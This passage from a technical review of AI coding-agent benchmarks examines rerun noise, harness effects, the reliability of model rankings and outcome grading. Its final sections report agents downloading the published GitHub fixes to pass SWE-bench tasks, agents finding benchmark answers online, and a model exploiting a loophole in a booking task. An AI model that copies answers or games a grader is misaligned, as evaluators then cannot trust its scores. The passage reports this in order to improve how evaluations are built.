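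Half of the setups used a temperature of 0, which should make the model choose its most likely next token every time. Their scores still varied about as much as the others' scores, because rounding and the way a server groups requests can change a token. In one pair of trials on a task from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. In one trial it then searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

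An agent's overall score varies less between runs than its results on individual test cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16 changed from run to run. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because gains on some cases mostly cancelled losses on others.

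A short calculation connects the two. Suppose an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, independently in each trial. Two runs then disagree on that task with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this over all N tasks is the flip rate f, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If the tasks don't affect one another, the difference between the two runs' scores has a standard deviation of

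√(f/N).

With a flip rate of 13%, the standard deviation of the gap between two single runs is 1.6 points on 500 tasks and 5.4 points on 45. A gap has to be about twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

More runs reduce the noise. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, then detecting a true difference of δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

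n = 15.7 σ²/δ²

runs of each agent. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ of 1.5 points, a 5-point difference needs two runs of each agent, a 2-point difference needs nine and a 1-point difference needs 36. These numbers apply to one fixed set of tasks.

The missing rerun also affects the variance split described earlier. In a crossed design with one run per pairing, chance variation is counted as part of the interaction between model and harness, so a model can seem to suit a harness when it only scored well there by chance. Wang and colleagues avoid this in *MedicalHarness* by adding a fourth part to the split for variation between repeated runs.

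### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han designed their study to compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the test again. They ran seven models, from two small open Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

They divided SWE-bench Verified by difficulty. The hard set contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a human more than an hour, and the larger set contains 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the larger one. Each agent could take up to 300 steps and had no web access, since agents with access had looked up the published fixes.

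On the hard set, rerunning the test flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did changing the harness. Changing the model flipped 26%. The overlap in the files that agents edited followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two trials edited exactly the same files, reruns averaged 0.80, harness changes 0.79 and model changes 0.74.

The equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they look. Let qᵢ be the chance of solving task i in the second harness. The flip rate from swapping harnesses exceeds the average rerun flip rate of the two harnesses by the mean of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², so small differences between harnesses barely change the flip rate. A harness that raised the chance of solving every task by five percentage points would add only 0.25 percentage points. Equal flip rates therefore count against each harness reliably solving its own set of tasks, but not against a modest gain spread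 over many tasks.

Average scores are better evidence on that. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The Qwen rows show first runs, the DeepSeek row averages two runs, and the Opus row covers the 391 tasks that Opus completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
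|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

The average difference is near zero because small differences in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Code scored 1 to 2 points lower than mini-SWE-agent with the two Qwen models and about 2 points higher with the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant.

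The DeepSeek row shows why one run isn't enough to establish a harness effect. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correcting for three comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on two other benchmarks. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 questions about financial data, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

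### How small a difference the test could detect

The hard set is too small to compare two harnesses with one model. A paired test uses only the tasks on which the two runs disagree, and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if the harness made no difference. If the runs disagree on d tasks and all of them favour one harness, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)ᵈ. That is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six, so fewer than six disagreements cannot reach the 5% level.

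Two runs on the hard set disagree on about six tasks. At that rate, the test has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference, however large, and about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. On the larger set, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

Averaged over models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are very likely within 2 points of each other on these tasks. But for each of the two Qwen models, the results rule out only differences larger than 5 points. Developers often announce improvements smaller than that, and Liu and Han's single-model comparisons would usually fail to detect them.

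### Two large effects in opposite directions

OpenCode produced the clearest exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, which is more than chance can easily explain.

Liu and Han traced part of this gap to a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single response. In 34 trials, the model's last response hit the limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those trials failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 trials, but it almost always prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the limit.

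Two follow-up tests left the explanation plausible but unproven. On 73 tasks where OpenCode had hit the limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials with a higher limit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). On 41 tasks where OpenCode had failed with a cut-off response or no edits, its success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4% when it used Claude Code's instruction to continue, which could also be chance.

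OpenCode solved 58.5% of the 41 tasks that had failed the first time when it tried them again with nothing changed, because the model seldom hit the limit again. The 8 to 9 point gap comes from one run in each harness, so another run might well show a smaller gap, although the model could then hit the limit on other tasks.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode scored highest of the three harnesses. It solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23, but this was the largest gap in 21 comparisons on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. On the larger set, the same model's scores in these two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

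Nevertheless, OpenCode's standing relative to the other two harnesses varied across the seven models more than chance would predict. Turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning also affected its score differently in each harness, lowering it by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but making no clear difference in Claude Code or OpenCode.

### Similar scores at different costs

Harnesses with similar scores can have very different costs. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set cost 3 to 4 times as much per trial in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code sent about 2.1 times as much text per step and took 1.6 times as many steps, so its total input was about 3.4 times as large.

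The difference was much smaller with other models. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set.

A harness with short instructions isn't always the cheapest. If a harness sends P tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, and each step adds g tokens to the history, then n steps use roughly

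nP + g·n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps, sent 16,600 tokens of instructions each time and added about 1,300 tokens per step. Mini-SWE-agent sent only 800 tokens of instructions and added about 1,000 per step, but took 141 steps. The formula gives about 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent. The extra steps outweighed the savings on instructions.

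Vats and Golev report a much larger difference in token use. They ran two models in three open harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. That ratio is hard to believe, because Goose's total for one of the models comes to about 750 tokens per turn, too few for a harness that sends its instructions and the growing history with every call. Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated input. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts both include repeated input, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

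### Studies that found larger gaps

Several other studies report score gaps between harnesses that are far larger than the variation between reruns. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, for example, Devstral-2, an open coding model, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in their minimal harness and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven general-purpose harnesses, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, on 350 software tasks. It runs each harness three times with each of three models. The largest gap between harnesses was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models, whereas Liu and Han found that no harness leads consistently.

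Liu and Han also quote a 23.8-point spread across harnesses from *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on realistic workflows.

*How good is your harness?* found that harness and model matter about equally on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5's scores on that leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. These comparisons cover many real products, but the results come from different teams that chose what to submit, so a gap between two entries may reflect more than the harness.

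*OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make software written for one operating system work on another. On 91 tasks with Linux as the target, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 in SWE-agent and 21 in OpenHands. A task counted as solved for this model if either of two runs solved it, so these scores don't show how much the runs varied. Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 18 and 24 tasks depending on the harness. That six-task gap is statistically significant only if the model solved every task in the higher-scoring harness that it solved in the lower-scoring one.

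### Studies that found smaller gaps

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) tested agents on 101 bugs from Microsoft's business software, which uses a specialised programming language called AL. They ran each setup five times. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1 point higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code. Neither difference was significant. Changing the model within Copilot produced gaps of 5.3 and 7.1 points in two comparisons, both significant. Sun and Hansen conclude that the model appears to matter more than the choice between these two harnesses.

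The largest gap Vats and Golev found between harnesses was 8 points, from one run on 50 tasks, and the interval around it reaches zero. Their two models differed by 4 to 10 points within the same harness. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), where scores varied by 4.9 points across harnesses and 16.8 across models.

The √(f/N) formula allows a rough comparison of these studies. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the gap that chance alone would produce between two harnesses, assuming a flip rate of 13% and averaging over each study's runs. Weaker agents may flip more often, which would increase these values.

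| Study | Tasks | Runs per pairing | Largest harness gap (points) | Chance variation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 28.6 | 0.5 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | 350 | 3 | 24.3 | 1.1 |
| Liu and Han, hard set | 45 | 2 | 14.4 | 3.8 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 447 | 1 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Jin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
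| Sun and Hansen | 101 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Chance could plausibly explain the gaps in the last three rows, particularly since each is the largest of several, but it can't explain those in the first two. So the studies disagree partly because some are too small to measure a harness effect, and partly because they measured different things.

### Faulty connections between harness, model and test

The largest differences often come from faults in how the parts fit together. Before a benchmark can score a harness, someone has to write an adapter, the code that passes the task to the harness and collects the answer. *Claw-SWE-Bench* shows that scores can depend heavily on the adapter. SWE-bench requires each answer to be a patch, a text listing the lines to remove and add. With a basic adapter, OpenClaw's model had to write the patch itself, and a wrong line number or a missing line break could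 make the whole patch unusable. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks this way.

With a better adapter, the model edited the files directly and the testing software generated the patch, and the same model in the same harness solved 71.2%. This 52-point difference between adapters is larger than any harness gap in the table, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well OpenClaw or GLM 5.1 fixes bugs. A tester who had run only the basic adapter could easily have concluded that OpenClaw was a poor harness. (Liu and Han quote somewhat different figures from this benchmark, with 19.1% and 73.4% for the two adapters and 27.4 points for the largest harness gap.)

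A model's output can also be incompatible with the harness. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) tested four small open models in five harnesses on 413 software tasks. The model gpt-oss-20B solved 66 tasks in Codex but only 2 in mini-SWE-agent. The study's version of mini-SWE-agent accepted commands only in the model's visible reply, and gpt-oss sometimes produced reasoning without one.

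In that study, Codex's instructions told models to edit files with a tool that the test setup didn't always offer. After a refusal, Qwen3-Coder tried to use the missing tool again in 7.7% of the trials that Zarzycki examined, while gpt-oss did so in 91.5%. Some of gpt-oss's failures in Codex may therefore come from this faulty instruction.

These effects are real for anyone who uses that exact combination. But a developer could fix many of them in a day, so they are a poor guide to how much harness design matters once everything works.

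### Mature harnesses and tight limits

Liu and Han chose three widely used products that all work reasonably well. *Claw-SWE-Bench* included a wider range. In its tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scores of Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and nanobot were within 2.1 points of one another, about as close as those of Liu and Han's harnesses with the same model. GenericAgent scored 10 points below Hermes Agent but cost a third as much to run. A study should therefore find much larger gaps if it includes bare or very economical harnesses than if it compares only the leading ones.

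Limits on steps or tokens can create a gap between harnesses that would otherwise tie. Liu and Han checked this by rescoring finished trials of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting a success only if the trial had stayed within a set output limit. Without a limit, the three harnesses solved between 82.7% and 82.9% of the larger set. With a limit of about 7,900 output tokens, Claude Code solved 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The harnesses that typically used less output scored higher.

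Agents might have worked differently if they had known about the limit, so these numbers don't predict a real test with a tight budget. They do suggest one reason the harness had a large effect in the three-by-three experiment, where agents in the minimal harness often ran out of steps.

### What the task asks of the harness

A harness affects scores less when the task gives it little to do. The agents in *BC-Bench* worked on the code as plain text, without access to the environment that runs it. They couldn't compile or test an edit, so the two harnesses had few chances to differ in how they handled errors.

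SWE-bench Verified may also understate the value of harnesses because models may remember some of the published fixes, as OpenAI's audit suggested, and a model that remembers a fix needs little help from its harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code without a shell, when it couldn't run any code, and 35 or 36 with one. Liu and Han's spreadsheet and data tasks make it less likely that memory explains their whole result, but they tested only one model on those tasks.

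Single runs can also make harnesses look more specialised than they are. Zarzycki found that Qwen3-Coder solved 100 of 411 tasks in DeepSeek's harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 tasks were solved in both. He presents this as evidence that similar totals can hide different abilities. The two runs disagreed on 75 tasks, or 18%, while Liu and Han's reruns disagreed on a median of 13% with the same harness. Much of the difference Zarzycki observed could therefore have appeared if he had run either harness twice.

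### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

If strong models need less help, the gaps between harnesses should narrow over time. *Finding the Right Fit* cites *Harness-Bench* as evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. Starace's GAIA results, described earlier, were mixed.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little and the middle ones more, while the strongest scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex harness, but that a very good one can manage without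 it.

The decline among the Qwen models was 3.3 points, which is weak evidence by itself. At a flip rate of 13%, the gap between two single runs on 300 tasks has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the difference between two such gaps has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Hu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, but Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that some remains. Public leaderboard scores also show a decline, though, with OpenHands beating mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

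The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent must recreate a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7 to 8 points higher in those two products than in mini-SWE-agent. The two models' gains were similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Mini-SWE-agent's near tie with Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't hold for this kind of work.

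Hu and colleagues then added one feature at a time to mini-SWE-agent to see which ones helped on ProgramBench. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for the Qwen model and 3.5 for the DeepSeek model. Letting the model hand work to specialised helpers, for example to test the program's behaviour, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Shortening the history cut the input by more than half but lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because agents lost requirements and debugging details they needed later.

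## Does a ranking of agents also rank the models inside them?

The ranking of two models can reverse when they run in a different harness. *Harness-Bench* tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks. In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7 out of 100 and Kimi-K3 scored 60.0. In OpenCode, Kimi-K3 scored 69.5 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1.

A company that has already chosen Claude Code needs only the first comparison, if it trusts a small lead from one run. A researcher who wants to know which model is better has two conflicting answers. The same scores can therefore be good evidence about agents but poor evidence about models. Researchers can use generalizability theory, a branch of statistics, to measure how reliable the scores are for each purpose.

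### Choosing what to rank

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1960s for exams and psychological tests. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* applies it to creativity tests that ordinary people mark. The researchers want to rank the people who took the test, so a person is the "object of measurement". The raters and the test items are "facets", meaning conditions that could have been different. A rater who marks everyone down equally doesn't change the ranking, but a rater who likes one person's sense of humour can.

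In an agent test, the model can be treated as the person, the tasks as the items and the harnesses as the raters. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the conditions in the study, and fixed otherwise. The harness is therefore fixed if the tester wants to know which model is best in mini-SWE-agent, but random if the tester wants to know which is best across harnesses in general, in which case the harnesses in the test are only a sample.

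The analysis starts with a generalizability study, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with twice as many tasks.

### When the interaction is signal and when it is error

A company choosing a product needs to measure the whole agent, because it is buying the match between model and harness too. *Harness-Bench* measured the benefit of a good match. Choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of new tasks that agents completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, but hardly changed the average score, which gives partial credit.

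For someone ranking models, the same match is error, because it would disappear in another harness. With σ² for variance and n for the number of tasks (T) or harnesses (H), the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_rest/(n_T·n_H)).

- σ²_M is how much the models differ once their results are averaged over all the tasks and harnesses of interest. It is the signal.
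- σ²_MT is the interaction between model and task: some models are unusually good at some tasks. More tasks average it out.
- σ²_MH is the interaction between model and harness. Only more harnesses average it out.
- σ²_rest is everything else, including chance. More tasks or more harnesses both reduce it.

The difficulty of the tasks and the general quality of the harnesses don't affect how the models rank, because they shift every model's score equally. This is true only if every model attempts the same tasks in the same harnesses.

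Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between measured scores and the long-run averages they are supposed to reflect. If the scores and averages both follow a bell curve, a ranking with reliability R has a probability of ½ + arcsin(√R)/π of placing two randomly chosen models in the right order. That probability is 75% when R is 0.5 and 85% when R is 0.8.

The formula for whole agents moves the harness variance and the interaction into the signal:

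(σ²_M + σ²_H + σ²_MH) / (σ²_M + σ²_H + σ²_MH + (σ²_MT + σ²_HT + σ²_rest)/n_T).

Adding tasks shrinks all the remaining error, so how close a ranking of agents comes to perfect reliability depends only on how many tasks the tester can run.

### An invented example

Suppose the model variance is 1 and the interaction between model and harness is 0.5. Every model runs in the same two harnesses, on so many tasks that the task terms vanish. The reliability of the model ranking is then

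1 / (1 + 0.5/2) = 0.8,

and no number of extra tasks can raise it. A ranking of the agents from the same data would have a reliability of 1. More harnesses help the model ranking, but each adds less than the one before.

| Harnesses | Reliability for models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 89% |

Real tests have a limited number of tasks. If σ²_MT is 1 and σ²_rest is 3.3, then 50 tasks in two harnesses give a reliability of 0.77. Doubling the number of tasks raises it to 0.78, while doubling the number of harnesses instead raises it to 0.86 with the same number of trials.

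### Nine benchmarks, ranked two ways

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to about 30,900 trials from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the trials come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. A model at two reasoning settings counts as two models. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks, and serve only to check one of the results.

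For each leaderboard benchmark, they estimated the variances from individual passes and failures. The table shows their median estimates, except in the last column, which extends the formula to a second harness.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses in the data | Agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Models, unlimited tasks, two harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.943 |
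| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.913 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.812 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.711 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.548 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.491 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.347 |
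| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.265 |

All nine benchmarks rank agents reliably, but their reliability for models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. By the bell-curve formula, the least reliable benchmark would order 63% of pairs of models correctly and the most reliable 87%, compared with 50% by guessing. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability for models by at most 0.097, and by only 0.002 for USACO and 0.005 for Online Mind2Web, the two benchmarks with the most tasks.

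Hardy and colleagues say these limits reflect the harnesses the leaderboard used, but their published variance shares yield the same numbers only if each model is run in one harness. On GAIA, the models account for 4.2% of the variance and the interaction between model and harness for 7.9%. With unlimited tasks, reliability would therefore be about 0.35 with one harness and 0.52 with two. The paper's average estimate is 0.33, close to the one-harness figure, so the low limits apply to a ranking made in a single harness. Averaging each model's results over both GAIA harnesses would improve reliability far more than adding any number of tasks.

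The paper also estimates how well two harnesses agree on the order of the models. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. It is high on CORE-Bench Hard even though Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 changed places there by wide margins, because the estimate covers 34 models, many of them far apart in ability, and a few large reversals near the top do little to the order of the whole list. A reader choosing between the two best models therefore can't rely on the average agreement.

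Reliable rankings also don't guarantee reliable scores, and safety thresholds depend on scores. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability fell on all nine benchmarks when they included shifts that affect every model equally in the error. On several benchmarks, it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed.

### Two or three harnesses are a small sample

Each benchmark in the study had only two or three harnesses, and many models ran in just one of them. On USACO, 13 models formed 14 pairs of model and harness, so only one model ran in both harnesses. Results from one model can't show whether different models do better in different harnesses, and the estimate for USACO depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

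The uncertainty is large elsewhere too. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so their rankings might be unrelated or moderately similar. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947. The two intervals don't overlap, which supports the claim that agreement differs between benchmarks, but the exact order of the nine benchmarks in the table is much less certain.

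The harnesses aren't a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a generalist harness with one built for that benchmark, and that contrast may produce more interaction than two mature products would. One of the three harnesses for τ-bench Airline, the benchmark with the 0.097 gain, is the one the leaderboard's team had discarded because its prompt contained examples from the test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues note that the leaked examples were in the airline tasks.

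Hardy and colleagues found SciCode highly reliable using the log-odds of success, but they report that its reliability is noticeably lower when calculated from ordinary scores. Log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, and every model in the study's data solved less than 10% of SciCode. Models that are well separated on the log-odds scale may therefore be only a few points apart on a leaderboard.

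### Missing reruns

The data contain few reruns of the same model in the same harness on the same task. Hardy and colleagues cautiously put all the unexplained variation into the error term. Random variation that affects each task separately has little effect on the estimates because it averages out over dozens of tasks. A fault that affects a whole run, such as a provider serving a degraded version of the model that day, is a bigger problem because the analysis would count it as interaction.

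Wang and colleagues did repeat their medical tests, running each pairing of model and harness three times. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. The 12% overstates the interaction, since about half of it could be noise. With five models and five harnesses, there are 16 independent ways for an interaction to appear and 50 for differences between reruns, so chance alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 18% × 16/50, or 6%.

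### The models in the comparison matter as much as the harnesses

*Harness-Bench* has much better harness coverage because it ran all ten models in all seven harnesses, though it ran each combination only once. With the 274 tasks held fixed, its published scores imply that a ranking of the models has a reliability of 0.51 when based on one harness, 0.67 when based on two and 0.81 when based on four. These results, from more harnesses and newer models, support the general pattern that Hardy and colleagues found.

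But the result depends strongly on which models are included. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept calling tools that Goose doesn't have. Without Qwen, reliability for one harness rises from 0.51 to 0.77. Also leaving out Gemma-4-31B, the other weak model, removes most of the difference in ability between the models, and reliability drops to 0.33. The eight remaining models average between 65.8 and 70.7, about as close together as the leading entries on many leaderboards.

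The three-by-three experiment by Zhang and colleagues is an extreme case because they chose models that were almost tied. The models' averages differed by less than we would expect from the interaction alone, so the estimated model variance and the reliability are both zero.

So a benchmark's reliability is always specific to a particular group of models. A test that easily separates a small open model from a leading one may be useless for ranking the latest releases from the big companies. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend re-estimating reliability whenever the group changes.

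### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

The paper's other remedy is to pool benchmarks. If the tester wants to know which model is best across many kinds of work, a model's unusual strength on one benchmark is another source of error, which adding tasks from that benchmark can't remove. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data show the same pattern.

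Running 14 tasks from each benchmark would give an estimated reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100, which is 83% less than the cost of the full set. To check this approach, the researchers repeatedly drew small random sets of tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the full set, but the top model was the same in only 83% of draws. The check can't detect a bias from the harnesses because it would affect the small sets and the full set alike.

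Comparing the results with other benchmarks is a better test. The researchers' ranking, which was adjusted for tasks and harnesses, agreed more closely with four outside benchmarks than a ranking by average score did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the adjusted ranking averaged 0.79 and the ranking by average score 0.46. The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models and none was conclusive by itself.

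Adding airline-booking tasks to the pool may make an overall ranking more reliable, but it does little to help someone find the best model for fixing Python bugs. The quality of the benchmarks matters more than their number. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separated the models best, reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, both directly and in three harnesses. For the five models with complete data, the combined safety score had a reliability of only 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The main reason was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks, which accounted for 59% of the variance in the analysis. Even with 12 benchmarks and 8 harnesses, the projected reliability was only 0.51. Separate scores for each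 kind of safety would be more useful here than adding more benchmarks and harnesses to the combined score.

### What to buy next

A designer whose leaderboard ranks agents should usually spend extra money on tasks and reruns, because the choice of harness is part of what the leaderboard measures. Most of the benchmarks in the table already rank agents very reliably, so their designers could even spend less.

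Adding a second harness improves the reliability of a model ranking more than adding tasks does. For the design with 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 with one harness when using the pooled variance estimates of Hardy and colleagues, slightly above the paper's own 0.71. Doubling the number of tasks raises reliability from 0.73 to 0.74, while running the original tasks in a second harness raises it to 0.82 with the same number of trials.

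The size of that gain is uncertain because the interaction between model and harness is hard to estimate from these data. If the interaction is at the bottom of its 95% interval, the second harness would add 0.04 and doubling the tasks would add 0.02. If it is at the top, they would add 0.14 and 0.01. The second harness adds more in both cases, but its engineering costs could outweigh a small gain. The designer should also read some transcripts before trusting the new scores, in case a faulty connection has distorted them.

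The same models should run in both harnesses, because otherwise the designer can't tell a strong model from a helpful harness. A subset of the tasks is enough to start with, along with reruns of some model-harness pairings on another day. If the interaction between model and harness is small compared with the differences between models, the designer can return to one harness and use the remaining budget for more tasks. If it is large, adding a third and fourth harness is more useful than running another thousand tasks in the first.

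## Is checking the final result enough?

Testing with a second harness makes a ranking of models more reliable, but it can't correct grading mistakes. Most agent benchmarks grade only the outcome, using a program that checks the final state of the environment but not how the agent got there. The alternative is to also have a person or another model read and grade the transcript of what the agent did.

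Outcome grading is fast, cheap and repeatable. Two testers who run the same grading program on the same edited repository get the same verdict. It also leaves the agent free to find a solution nobody foresaw. Defenders of outcome grading can add that users mostly care whether the bug is gone.

But a program can recognise only the results its designers thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking task described earlier for this reason, even though the loophole it found served the customer well. Someone who reads the transcript can see what happened and decide whether it should count as a failure. That decision isn't obvious, because an airline may not want an agent that helps customers get around its rules.

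Some tasks also include steps that don't show up in the final result. Anthropic describes a test for a customer service agent that has to verify a customer's identity and pay a refund. The refund looks the same in the company's records whether or not the agent verified the customer, so a grader has to look at the tool calls.

### Successes that came from looking up the answer

Liu and Han gave agents web access in their early runs. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), for example by downloading the corrected file from GitHub. They then edited a file in all but two of those trials. SWE-bench's hidden tests can't detect the fetching, because the published fix passes them by design.

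Among scored trials, agents passed 96% of those in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. If copying caused the whole 25-point gap and happened in 71% of trials, it added about 18 points to the average score. This estimate is rough because agents may have looked up fixes more often on some tasks than on others. The Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so a comparison of model families would have understated their relative performance by nearly as much.

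Liu and Han discarded these runs and enforced the ban in the network instead of in the prompt. A programmer at work would be right to look for an existing fix, so whether this counts as cheating depends on what the tester wants to measure. The online scores were nearly useless as a measure of how well a model repairs code.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the effect was much smaller. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts using Docent, software from the research organisation Transluce that searches transcripts for behaviour a tester describes. On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer, either on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper. They describe three of these cases, and in two the agent carried on without using it.

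Twelve agents attempted 33 questions each, or about 400 trials. Even if all eight discoveries had turned a failure into a success, the average score would have risen by only 2 points. But one copied answer can raise a single agent's score by 3 points.

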